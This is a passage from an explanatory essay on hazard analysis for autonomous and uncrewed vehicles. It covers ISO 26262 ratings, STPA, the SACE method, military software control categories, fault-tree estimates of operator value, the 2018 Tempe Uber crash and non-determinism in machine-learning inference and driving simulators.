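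The gap between the two standards can also mislead engineers about which components matter. ISO 26262 combines severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability into a rating from A to D. Hazards below A are labelled "QM" (quality management) and need no special safety measures under the standard. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues argue in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) that engineers wrongly treat components with this label as harmless. A QM rating concerns malfunctions, but a perception network can cause a hazard without malfunctioning.

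One example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The perception system mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway, and the car offers the feature. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and collides with something. Under ISO 26262 the hazard is rated QM (quality management), partly because a driver is responsible for supervising the car. Under ISO 21448 the same hazard needs further assessment because its severity and controllability ratings are both above zero.

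The argument is convincing as a warning about what QM means, but the example doesn't show that the feature is too dangerous, because Abbaspour and colleagues assume for the sake of discussion that the remaining risk is unacceptable. The two standards also give different results partly because the ISO 21448 check in the example leaves out exposure, while in ISO 26262 low exposure reduces the rating of rare situations. The case for reassessing QM components is stronger in a driverless vehicle, where analysts can't assume that a driver will step in when they rate a hazard.

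### What STPA adds to guidewords

Analysts use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson of MIT, to find unsafe control actions. As Hawkins describes it in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, they first name the accidents and hazards that concern them and draw a diagram of what controls what, which can include people. They then ask when it would be unsafe for a controller to fail to give a command, give it incorrectly, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or apply it too briefly or for too long. Finally, they work out how each unsafe action could happen, based on each controller's model of what it controls.

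These four kinds of unsafe command closely resemble ordinary guidewords, so much of the benefit probably comes from drawing the diagram and examining the controllers' assumptions. Suppose the supply vehicle drives off when its cargo door closes, because its planner treats a closed door as a sign that loading is over. A worker shuts the door to keep the rain out, then kneels in front of a wheel to pick up a strap. The door switch, the planner and the motors are all working, and an analyst applying guidewords to the switch would find nothing wrong, because its signal is correct. In STPA, the analyst asks when the command to drive off would be unsafe and what the planner would have to assume in order to give it, which leads to the assumption that a closed door means loading is over.

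Downes and Chung recommend adding both HAZOP and STPA to functional hazard assessment for uncrewed aircraft. In their example, an uncrewed aircraft must stay at least 500 feet (152 metres) from other aircraft, and a light aircraft is heading for the same landmark at the same height. Whether they stay far enough apart depends on how both aircraft react as the situation changes. Downes and Chung doubt that standard aviation methods such as fault trees, which trace how individual failures combine into an accident, can capture this kind of interaction. They support their recommendation with a table that scores combinations of methods, but admit that the comparison is somewhat subjective.

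STPA takes a lot of work. Hawkins cites a US government study of a car's lane-centring system. Analysts applied 7 guidewords to 24 functions and identified 113 hazardous malfunctions. An STPA of the same system found more than 1,000 causal factors. The two totals aren't directly comparable, since one malfunction can have many causes, but they give an idea of the scale. Hawkins considers the search for causes the hardest step of STPA, because it relies heavily on the analysts' knowledge and experience and lacks a systematic method.

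### Tasks that nobody wrote down

The driver of a crewed supply truck does many things that aren't in any specification, such as noticing a smell of burning, hearing someone shout, and looking under the truck before setting off. If the truck has no driver, engineers must build each of these tasks into the machine, give it to somebody else, or accept that nobody will do it. They can only make that choice for tasks that are on the list of functions.

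This is one reason why *Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)*, by Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center, proposes revising the method that civil aviation uses. The paper notes that in a conventional aircraft, failing to notice and avoid severe weather counts as human error, which is a matter of pilot qualification. In an autonomous aircraft, avoiding the weather may be the machine's job, so the same failure becomes a matter of design.

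The severity of a failure also depends more on the mission. An uncrewed aircraft that crashes during disaster relief has no one on board to injure, so the main concern is who or what it hits. A loss of power could therefore be far worse over a city than over farmland. The same aircraft might also survey a wildfire one day and deliver supplies the next, with different functions each time.

Mbaye and colleagues add that the aviation standard gives little guidance on how to identify functions, and that experts often derive different ones. Later safety work depends on the list of functions. If analysts leave out detecting that the load has shifted, nobody writes a requirement for it, and the vehicle can pass every test and still drop its load on someone.

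One proposed method has three steps. First, software searches incident reports for hazards that might apply to a new aircraft, and analysts decide which are relevant. Next, engineers describe the aircraft's functions in a formal modelling language. Finally, analysts run simulations to explore what happens when functions fail or conditions change. They could rerun these whenever the design or the mission changed, but a simulation takes considerable effort to build and check, and it still reflects its builders' assumptions.

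Old checklists need similar care. The MOD's 2007 checklist for aviation includes crew incapacitation, inexperience and excessive workload. These entries are still relevant to an uncrewed aircraft because the crew's jobs still need doing. "Crew incapacitation" could become "loss of the flight computer", and "inexperience" could become "conditions that were rare in the training data".

### Real and believed surroundings

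In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues at the University of York (2026) developed a method that works through scenarios and decisions. They argue that crewed systems often rely on the operator to handle unusual situations. An autonomous system has to handle them itself, so its analysts must study the operating environment more systematically.

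Analysts break each scenario into steps. Some steps are yes-or-no questions about the surroundings, such as whether there is an obstacle in the planned path, and others are decisions. For each decision, the analysts combine the real situation, what the machine believes about it, and the available choices. One of the guide's examples is a mobile robot that may meet an object in its path. Some of the combinations are:

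| Is an object there? | Does the robot believe so? | What the robot does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Continues at the same speed | Collision |
| Yes | Yes | Continues at a lower speed | Less severe collision |
| Yes | Yes | Changes its path to keep a safe distance | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | Stops and waits | Possible obstruction |
| Yes | No | Continues at the same speed | Collision |
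| No | No | Continues at the same speed | Safe |

The fourth row shows the same kind of hazard as the supply vehicle waiting for someone to move the branch. The method also covers objects that exist only in the machine's world model. For example, a car at a roundabout stops for a cyclist who isn't there, and the vehicle behind could hit the car.

Hawkins and colleagues define a hazardous scenario by what the machine is doing, the real state of its surroundings and the decision it makes. They leave out the machine's beliefs about its surroundings because a false belief is a possible cause of the hazard rather than part of it. A robot that drives on because it fails to detect an object is therefore in the same hazardous scenario as one that detects the object and drives on anyway. This keeps the list of scenarios shorter and stops analysts from overlooking bad decisions that follow from correct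 perception.

The number of combinations still grows quickly. Two real states, two beliefs and four choices make 16 combinations for a single decision, although some are impossible. The guide also recommends considering who is in the way and the state of the floor, because a collision that bruises an adult could break a small child's bones, and a wet floor makes braking less effective. If analysts distinguish adults from children and wet floors from dry ones, the total rises to 64.

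SACE covers only the hazards related to autonomy and assumes that engineers analyse the more conventional ones alongside. Engineers analysing the supply vehicle would still need the table of energy sources and the guidewords for ordinary functions such as steering.

### Can a list of functional hazards be complete?

An analyst can show that the team considered every function in its own description of the vehicle. If the supply vehicle has 24 functions and five phases of operation, seven guidewords produce 840 combinations, and a reviewer can check that the team considered all of them. But this check won't reveal functions missing from the description. The MOD warns that the list of hazards may be incomplete if the description leaves out subsidiary or non-obvious functions.

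Nobody can strictly prove that a list of physical or functional hazards is complete. A new type of battery, for example, might release a gas that no checklist mentions. But an inspector can check a list of physical hazards against the parked vehicle, part by part. To check a list of functional hazards in the same way, the inspector would need a list of every situation the vehicle could encounter.

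Mbaye and colleagues think it may be extremely hard or impossible for any team to identify all the potential hazards of new autonomous aircraft, and they expect analysts to update the list as they learn more. Bloomfield and colleagues set the more achievable standard of demonstrating that the team used all reasonable means to cover the issues. The main claim in SACE's model argument is more ambitious, that analysts have identified all hazardous scenarios, but the supporting claims are only that the identification is sufficient and that the checks give confidence in it. The evidence consists of reports on the team's analysis and on later checks, such as an independent review or a simulation, which can show that competent people worked carefully but not that they identified every hazardous scenario.

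Engineers can miss fewer hazards by using several methods with different weaknesses. MOD's *Hazard Identification and Analysis* lists methods including checklists, reviews of past accidents and functional failure analysis, and calls for a depth of analysis that matches the project's complexity and significance. Accident reports can reveal hazards that the analysts would not have imagined, but reports from crewed trucks will rarely mention the accidents that drivers prevented.

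Engineers could also estimate how many hazards they have missed, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose two teams analyse the supply vehicle separately. One finds 40 functional hazards, the other finds 50, and 25 appear on both lists, so together they have found 65. If the teams worked independently, the estimated total is 40 × 50 / 25 = 80, which leaves about 15 that neither team found. Engineers with similar training probably overlook many of the same things, so the true number is likely to be higher. The estimate also doesn't show how serious the missing hazards are or how often they will occur.

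An incomplete list of hazards matters more when a machine has no operator. A driver can respond to a situation that no analyst foresaw, such as a flooded track or a child on a sledge. In an uncrewed vehicle, engineers usually add a specific control only for a hazard they have identified. This supports the conclusion of Bloomfield and colleagues that functional risk is harder to reduce without an operator, although their paragraph on physical and functional hazards doesn't give this reason. They recommend reviewing the hazard analysis before each deployment in a new environment, because the hazards may differ there. Some controls also help with unlisted hazards. A lower top speed, for example, makes a collision less severe whatever caused it.

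## What changes when the operator is removed

The supply vehicle could injure a driver on board, but the driver could also stop it from injuring others. The first two premises of Bloomfield and colleagues correspond to these two roles. Removing the driver reduces exposure to some physical hazards, but it also leaves less room for operational controls on functional hazards.

### Person-hours around the vehicle

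Analysts can measure exposure in person-hours, the number of people near a machine multiplied by the hours they spend there. The table compares the supply vehicle with a crewed version over a year of 250 working days. All the figures are invented, and the table leaves out pedestrians.

| People | With a driver | Without a driver | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 2,000 | 0 | Nobody sits in the cab for eight hours a day |
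| Loading staff | 500 | 625 | They spend an extra half hour a day securing loads, which was the driver's job |
| Technicians | 100 | 200 | They clean and calibrate sensors and make the driver's daily checks |
| Rescue and recovery crews | 4 | 24 | Two people go out for an hour 12 times a year instead of twice |
| **Total** | **2,604** | **849** | |

Total exposure falls by about two-thirds, which supports the first premise. But exposure rises for everyone except the driver, and some of these people do more dangerous work. A technician may have the battery case open, while a driver sits in a closed cab with the case shut. Total exposure to the sharp bracket rises from 725 person-hours to 825, because the driver was near it only while securing loads, about 125 hours a year. The premise therefore holds for hazards of riding in the vehicle, such as a fire under the cab, but not for hazards of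 handling it. This doesn't contradict Bloomfield and colleagues, who wrote only about "some" physical hazards.

The size of the reduction also depends on the machine. A driverless taxi with one passenger carries one person instead of two, but a driverless bus with 30 passengers carries 30 people instead of 31, a drop of about 3%. A delivery drone never had anyone on board, so replacing its remote pilot with software barely changes physical exposure.

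Owners may also use a machine more if they don't have to pay a driver. If the supply vehicle ran for 20 hours a day instead of 8, and the other figures grew in proportion, the total would be about 2,120 person-hours, only 18% less than with a driver. The vehicle would do two and a half times the work, so exposure per load would still be much lower, but pedestrians along the route would meet it two and a half times as often.

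*Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, 2026) lists removing drivers from dangerous yards as a benefit of automation. The system moves delivery vans between washing, calibration, charging and loading stations without a driver. Drivers still drop off and collect the vans, and workers on foot and human-driven service vehicles share the yard. All eight hazardous events in the analysis are collisions with a pedestrian, so it doesn't show whether automation reduces people's exposure to electrical or fire risk.

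### Smoke that nobody smells

Counting person-hours treats the driver only as a possible victim. A driver can also keep a physical hazard from getting worse by smelling a hot cable, pulling over, switching off the power and perhaps putting out a small fire. After a crash, a conscious driver can tell rescuers what the vehicle is carrying. If a cable in the driverless supply vehicle starts to smoulder halfway between the two sites, no driver will be hurt, but the fire may grow until someone sees it from a distance.

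In the automated depot, Pandey and colleagues assign part of this job to the building. Its sensors must detect fire and smoke, and the central computer must have a protocol for managing a fire. This protection adds a functional hazard, as the temperature cut-out on an electric motor does, because the sensors may miss the smoke. The supply vehicle would need its own smoke detectors because it spends most of its time away from any building.

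Removing the driver can make an accident less likely to injure anyone on board but more likely to damage the load, the vehicle or a field, because the driver was an operational control on physical hazards as well as functional ones.

### Warnings and procedures without a driver

The second premise can be checked against the order of preference among controls. The first three options (eliminating the hazard, altering the design and adding safety features) don't need a driver, and some may become easier without one. Halving the supply vehicle's speed doubles its journey time, but the extra time costs less when no driver is being paid.

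Without an operator, a horn and a flashing light still alert pedestrians, but nobody sees a warning lamp on the dashboard. The car in the 2018 Tempe crash, a Volvo that Uber had converted for automated driving, was built with a collision warning for the driver and automatic emergency braking. In simulations described in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before. If nobody had been in the driver's seat, the warning would have had no effect.

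A driver who hears a false collision warning can look at the road and ignore it. If the warning signal were connected directly to the brakes, the car would brake at every false alarm. Without a driver, software has to judge whether each warning is real, and either braking for a false alarm or ignoring a real one can cause a collision.

When the operator is removed, procedures that the operator carried out stop working unless somebody else can follow them. An instruction to the driver to slow down on wet grass is one example. A rule that staff keep off the track works as well as it did before, because it doesn't depend on the driver.

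*Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) describes a vehicle that follows a maintenance vehicle along the hard shoulder of German motorways at about 10 km/h, with nobody on board and no human supervision. The protective vehicle could stray into traffic if it drove without the maintenance vehicle ahead, but the operating instructions forbid anyone to start it in that situation. The paper therefore gives the situation the lowest exposure rating, which means the hazard needs no special safety measures. A procedure still controls this hazard because the maintenance vehicle's crew can carry it out, whereas the supply vehicle travels alone.

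### How the ISO 26262 rating changes

ISO 26262 accounts for the driver through its controllability rating, which runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). This rating is combined with severity (S0 to S3) and exposure (E0 to E4) to determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). Adding the three digits gives the same result as the standard's table. A total of 7 is ASIL A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D. A lower total, or a zero in any rating, is QM (quality management).

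Suppose the supply vehicle's braking software malfunctions and the vehicle heads for a pedestrian at 10 m/s. The collision could kill (S3), and the vehicle meets pedestrians on most journeys (E4). The level then depends only on controllability:

| Controllability | Share of people who could avoid the harm | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | At least 99% | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | ASIL B |
| C2 | At least 90% | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | ASIL C |
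| C3 | Less than 90% | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | ASIL D |

If almost any driver could pull a separate handbrake in time, analysts might choose a controllability rating of C1. Without a driver, only the pedestrian can prevent the collision, and a pedestrian facing the other way has little chance. That suggests C3, so the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) rises from B to D.

A higher level means more work for the developers. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) reproduces the standard's advice on handling software errors, which covers independent parallel redundancy, where a second system does the same job separately. The standard makes no recommendation about this method at level B, recommends it at C and highly recommends it at D. The change from B to D therefore means that the design has to make up for the missing driver, roughly as the second premise predicts, and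 not that the finished vehicle is more dangerous.

### Other road users as the control

Stolte and colleagues published their full ratings, which companies rarely do. They note that when an unmanned vehicle carries no passengers, its controllability depends on the surrounding traffic. They also rated the vehicle in manual mode, with a driver who takes it to and from the roadworks, so some of the ratings can be compared:

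| Malfunction | Who might prevent the harm | Ratings | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerates in a convoy, driver on board | The driver, by braking instinctively | S3, E4, C0 | QM |
| Rolls slowly into a traffic lane, nobody on board | Approaching drivers | S3, E4, C1 | ASIL B |
| Steers sharply, driver on board | Nobody | S3, E4, C3 | ASIL D |
| Steers sharply, nobody on board | Nobody | S3, E4, C3 | ASIL D |
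| Fails to stop for a person on the hard shoulder, nobody on board | That person, by stepping aside | S2, E2, C1 | QM |

The first two rows suggest that a driver helps a lot against unintended acceleration, although the scenarios differ in speed and place. A driver doesn't help against sharp steering, because the analysts judged that a car is uncontrollable when its steering system suddenly turns the wheels as far as they go, even with someone at the wheel. Removing the operator therefore weakens protection only against hazards that develop slowly enough for a person to react.

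The analysts first gave lane-keeping the highest safety level, D, which applied to the sensors, the control software and the steering. They then added a separate limit on how far the wheels could turn in automated mode. With that limit, a vehicle that strays from the hard shoulder drifts sideways at perhaps 0.4 m/s and takes 2.5 seconds to move one metre into the next lane, so other drivers have time to brake or steer around it. The analysts therefore lowered lane-keeping to level B and assigned level D to the steering limit, which is simpler than the chain of functions that recognises lane markings.

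The last row of the table is less reassuring because its QM rating depends on the assumption that a person standing between the protective vehicle and a broken-down car will step aside. At its maximum speed of 12 km/h, the vehicle covers 10 metres in 3 seconds. That is enough time for someone who is watching to move, but someone changing a wheel next to loud traffic might not notice the vehicle. Stolte and colleagues say that their severity and controllability ratings rest purely on expert judgement.

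### Automatic braking as controllability

Pandey and colleagues used the same procedure for their automated depot and reached levels from QM to C. At low speed, with people kept out of the driving area, no safety goal rates above A. At higher speed, with pedestrians free to walk anywhere, three goals reach C: limiting speed, detecting obstacles with the building's sensors and keeping an emergency stop available.

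Two other goals, covering each van's own obstacle detection and its brakes, reach only B in the same conditions. The stated reason is that the van's automatic emergency braking provides some controllability even if the building's system doesn't intervene.

This reasoning has two problems. Controllability in ISO 26262 is about what people can do, and automatic braking is part of the machine. More seriously, the emergency braking depends on a signal from the van's obstacle detection and on working brakes, so it can't compensate if either fails, and those are the failures being rated. Without credit for emergency braking, both goals might well rise to C. It is hard to be certain, because the analysis gives the final levels but not the severity, exposure and controllability ratings behind them.

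An arithmetic error in the paper also matters more because the vans have no drivers. Each van must stop if it loses contact with the building for more than 3 seconds. The paper's justification is that a van at 15 mph travels 10 metres in that time, the range of its own sensors. But 15 mph is 6.7 m/s, so the van would travel 20 metres, twice as far as it can sense. A limit of 1.5 seconds would match the stated range.

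Someone at a dashboard in the depot can still stop any van, and workers can press buttons that stop all vehicles within 10 metres. The analysis treats the loss of this emergency stop as a separate hazard. A worker by the wall may notice a problem later than a driver would, and a van at 15 mph crosses those 10 metres in 1.5 seconds.

### What "autonomous" means in MIL-STD-882E

The Department of Defense takes a different approach in MIL-STD-882E. It considers the probability of a software failure "difficult at best" to determine, so it asks how much control the software has over dangerous hardware. The standard has five software control categories:

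| Category | Name | What happens if the software fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomous | No planned safeguard can detect the failure and intervene to prevent an accident |
| 2 | Semi-autonomous | Independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene, or an operator must act immediately |
| 3 | Redundant fault tolerant | Several independent safeguards cover each hazardous condition |
| 4 | Influential | An operator may receive poor information, but doesn't have to act to avoid an accident |
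| 5 | No safety impact | Nothing that affects safety |

"Autonomous" here describes the software's authority, whether or not anyone is on board. The software that fires a car's airbag might belong in category 1 even with a driver in the seat, because nobody can react in a few milliseconds. An uncrewed vehicle's software could belong in category 2 if an independent safety monitor had time to apply the brakes. The supply vehicle's driving software would probably be in category 2 with an attentive driver, but it moves to category 1 if there is neither a driver nor an equivalent safeguard.

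*Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) explains that software with more control needs more effort to assure, but the effort also depends on how severe an accident could be. Removing the driver moves the software from category 2 to category 1. If an accident could be catastrophic, this adds no checks, because both categories already require the fullest set, which covers requirements, architecture, design and code, together with in-depth safety testing. If the worst outcome is only critical, the move adds analysis of the code.

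For an accident that could kill someone, removing the driver can raise the ISO 26262 requirement by two levels but leave the US Department of Defense requirement unchanged. This is likely because the Department never relied much on a single operator to prevent accidents, which fits with how it ranks procedures and training low among ways to reduce risk.

### A fault tree for the supply vehicle

In the simplest fault tree for the supply vehicle, a collision requires two things: the software makes a dangerous error, and the operator fails to correct it in time. Suppose the software makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, and the operator misses one in ten. If the two failures are independent, the collision rate is:

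10⁻⁴ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵ per hour

Without the operator, nobody corrects the errors, and the collision rate is 10⁻⁴ per hour. A fleet of 50 vehicles, each running 2,000 hours a year, would have one collision a year with operators and ten without them.

*Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)* (Smith, 2018) uses fault trees to check which control category a piece of software belongs in. The method assumes that the software always fails, then calculates the probability of an accident. If an accident is then certain, the software is probably in category 1. If an operator can still prevent the accident, its probability equals the probability that the operator fails, and the software is in category 2. Two independent hardware safeguards that each fail once in 10,000 times would reduce the probability to 10⁻⁸.

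Smith's nominal operator fails only once in a thousand times, which is a hundred times better than the one in the supply vehicle. The choice matters a great deal, because the value of an operator depends on how many errors the operator misses:

| Dangerous errors the operator misses | Collisions per hour with the operator | Increase when the operator leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 times |
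| 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁵ | 10 times |
| 1 in 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 times |

The software's error rate is invented and would be hard to measure, but the last column doesn't depend on it.

The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent, and they may not be. Low sun, for example, can blind both the camera and the operator. Suppose half of the dangerous errors happen in low sun, and the operator misses half of those and a tenth of the others. The operator then misses 30% overall, and the collision rate is 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, three times the first estimate.

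### Operators who stop watching

One objection to the second premise is that operators were never very good controls. If the supply vehicle's operator misses half of all dangerous errors, the fleet of 50 has five collisions a year with operators and ten without. Removing the operators then doubles collisions instead of increasing them tenfold. Under ISO 26262, a person who fails half the time would hardly justify a rating better than C3, so removing that person might not change the required level.

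Operators who supervise automation are likely to become inattentive. Salay and colleagues point out that operators can become complacent because they think the automation is smarter than it is, and that their skills can decline when they seldom use them. Complacency and loss of skill can cause harm without any malfunction or misuse of the vehicle. The NTSB reviewed research on industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation, and found consistent evidence that people are very poor at watching automation for failures, especially when failures are rare.

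Better software can therefore make the operator less useful. If engineers cut the supply vehicle's error rate tenfold, to 10⁻⁵ per hour, but the operator grows bored and misses half of the errors instead of one in ten, the collision rate only halves, from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 mph (72 km/h) when Elaine Herzberg walked a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software did not identify the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact.

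The car didn't brake hard even after its software detected an emergency. Uber worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres, so the software suppressed braking for one second after detection. The delay gave the software time to check the danger and the operator time to take over, but the software didn't alert the operator when the delay began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the software was designed only to sound an alert and slow the car gradually. Partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other, Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving, leaving the operator as the main safeguard in an emergency.

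According to the NTSB, the operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. About six seconds before impact, she looked down again for five seconds. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation as the probable cause of the crash. It also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency. The company had cameras facing its operators but seldom checked the recordings. A few months before the crash, it had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Two people who each independently missed half of the dangerous errors would together miss only a quarter.

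If dangerous errors were equally likely at any moment, an operator who looked away for a third of the drive might miss about a third of them. That rate falls between those of the two operators in the fault tree. But the figure comes from one trip by one person, which investigators studied because someone had died, so it can't show how attentive operators usually are.

The crash supports the second premise in one respect, because an attentive operator would have been a valuable control. The NTSB concluded that such an operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car.

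It also gives some support to the objection, because removing the operator can change the design of the rest of the vehicle, which the fault tree holds fixed. Uber's engineers relied on the operator and left out braking that they could have provided, a choice that would have been much harder to justify for a car with nobody in it. In Volvo's simulations, emergency braking alone avoided the collision in 17 out of 20 versions of Herzberg's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's system on during automated driving and stopped suppressing the brakes.

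### Errors that leave with the operator

People who can correct a machine can also make mistakes. The supply vehicle's operator might override the software when it is right and steer into a ditch, or press the accelerator instead of the brake. A driver who controls the vehicle all day has many more chances to make mistakes, and can also get tired or speed.

The fault tree can include the operator's errors. If software errors would cause 10⁻⁴ collisions per hour without an operator, an operator who misses one in ten of them prevents 9 × 10⁻⁵ collisions per hour. An operator who misses half prevents 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or one collision every 20,000 hours. If that second operator also causes a collision every 10,000 hours, the vehicle is safer without them, even if engineers change nothing else.

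It can be difficult to decide which errors are the operator's. Apart from the fatal crash, the NTSB lists 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. In one of the others, an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane, and the operator took control, steered away and hit a parked car. That operator may have caused a minor collision or prevented a head-on one, depending on what the software would have done.

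## What "non-deterministic" means for a machine-learning system

The fault tree for the supply vehicle used an invented rate of dangerous software errors. Engineers would have to test the software to find the real rate. Bloomfield and colleagues' third premise is that such testing is hard because an autonomous system's behaviour is interactive and possibly non-deterministic.

A deterministic program always produces the same output from the same input. In discussions of machine learning, people use "non-deterministic" more loosely, for at least five different problems:

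| Problem | What happens | What it does to a test |
|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run variation | Identical inputs produce different outputs | The result may not repeat |
| Sensitivity | A tiny change of input changes the output sharply | A pass says little about nearby cases |
| Missing specification | The system learned from examples, and nobody has written down everything it should do | Testers may not know what counts as a pass |
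| Change between versions | Retraining or an update alters the behaviour | An old pass may no longer hold |
| Reactions | Other people and machines respond to the system | A pass covers only the reactions in the test |

Only run-to-run variation fits the strict definition.

### Why the order of addition matters

Run-to-run variation can start with rounding. Computers often store numbers in single precision, a format that keeps about seven significant digits. Near 100 million (10⁸), neighbouring single-precision numbers are 8 apart, so the computer rounds 100,000,001 back to 100,000,000. The order of a calculation then changes its result:

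(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1

In the first calculation, the 1 disappears before the subtraction. A neural network adds up long lists of numbers in this way, and a graphics processor splits each sum among many small processors. If it splits the sum differently, the total can change slightly. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab (2025) added eight numbers whose correct total was zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

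Rounding alone doesn't make a program's output vary between runs, though. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) points out that a rounding error is the same every time if the program, hardware, settings and order of execution stay the same. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same answer each time. If the program, hardware and settings stay the same, rounding can make the output vary only when the order of execution changes.

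### Repeatable language models and their cost

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can answer the same question differently at busy and quiet times, even if it always picks the word with the highest score. This is mostly because a server processes several people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the processor splits its sums.

The differences in the scores are tiny, but they can change which word is chosen when two are nearly tied. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which one score fell from 24.625 to 24.5. This put a different word first, and the rest of the text diverged from there.

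Many models also choose words at random by design. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) separates this from the numerical causes because the remedies differ. A fixed seed, the number that starts a random-number generator, makes the random choices repeatable but does not affect the order in which numbers are added.

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the key operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding these operations to SGLang, a program for running language models. In tests of 50 trials each, the normal version produced up to 18 different outputs, while the repeatable version produced only one in every test. With a fixed seed, random word choices also became repeatable.

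The repeatable version was 34% slower on average, while the original from Thinking Machines Lab was 61.5% slower. Qi and colleagues reduced the extra delay to 0.5–0.8% by fixing the batch size and the layout of the protected request, without rewriting operations. Their guarantee holds only while the hardware, software and batch size stay the same. *DiFR* (2025) notes that real deployments often mix several types of processor and software, which makes exact repetition harder.

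Variation in outputs should be easier to avoid in the supply vehicle than in a chatbot. The vehicle's computer handles no strangers' requests and can process the same number of camera images in every cycle, which removes the main cause of variation in language models. Engineers would still need to check for other causes, because on one type of processor, Qi and colleagues got different outputs from a single request with nothing else in the batch until they switched off one standard software component. A slower network would also make the vehicle less safe. If the network normally takes 0.1 seconds per image, a 34% slowdown means that the vehicle travels another 34 centimetres at top speed before it reacts.

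### Driving tests that pass and fail

A vehicle's software consists of several programs that run at once and exchange messages, so timing can vary even when the arithmetic doesn't. Most evidence about this comes from simulators, where engineers can in principle repeat a test exactly. They call a test "flaky" if the same software sometimes passes it and sometimes fails.

Chance and colleagues repeated simple encounters between vehicles and pedestrians in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on a game engine. Across runs with the same setup, positions deviated from their average by up to 59 cm, which is enough to turn a near miss into a collision. Deviations stayed within 1 cm only when the computer ran at no more than 75% of its capacity and each run ended at the first collision.

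Two larger studies ran every test ten times and counted how often such differences changed a test's result. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) checked up to four requirements separately, such as staying in lane and keeping a safe distance from other cars. *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin) counted a result as changed if the number of violations of any safety rule changed.

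| Study | Simulator and driving system | Tests | Tests with changed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA, simple controller without a deep neural network | 1,000 | Up to 16% |
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA, separate modules, some with deep networks | 1,000 | Up to 6% |
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA, one deep network from sensors to controls | 100 | Up to 40% |
| Amini and colleagues | BeamNG, built-in driver, roads with traffic | 1,000 | Up to 74% |
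| Amini and colleagues | BeamNG, built-in driver, empty single-lane road | 1,000 | 1% |
| Osikowicz and colleagues | CARLA, deep network | 220 | 44% |
| Osikowicz and colleagues | MetaDrive, small neural network | 1,000 | 0.3% |

"Up to" marks the rate for the requirement with the most flaky tests. The two studies used different scenarios, driving systems and criteria, so the table isn't a fair ranking of the simulators. But it shows that the same kind of test can be almost perfectly repeatable in one set-up, while a single run can be close to useless in another.

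Discarding runs that look wrong would not solve the problem. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests, and only one contained something physically impossible, a street that disappeared from under the car. The others showed unstable control or ordinary driving with small differences.

Osikowicz and colleagues also looked for when two runs first differed. In CARLA, runs diverged in all 220 scenarios, and in 217 of them they did so within the first three sets of sensor data, which suggests that the cause is how the simulator starts up. In MetaDrive, runs diverged in 71 of 1,500 scenarios, and the learned driver was the first to differ in only 9 of those.

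Some of the variation comes from the driving software, so better simulators would not remove all of it. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware. In both, the planning module produces the same output whenever it receives the same input. But it uses the latest messages from the other modules, and a slight delay can change which messages those are.

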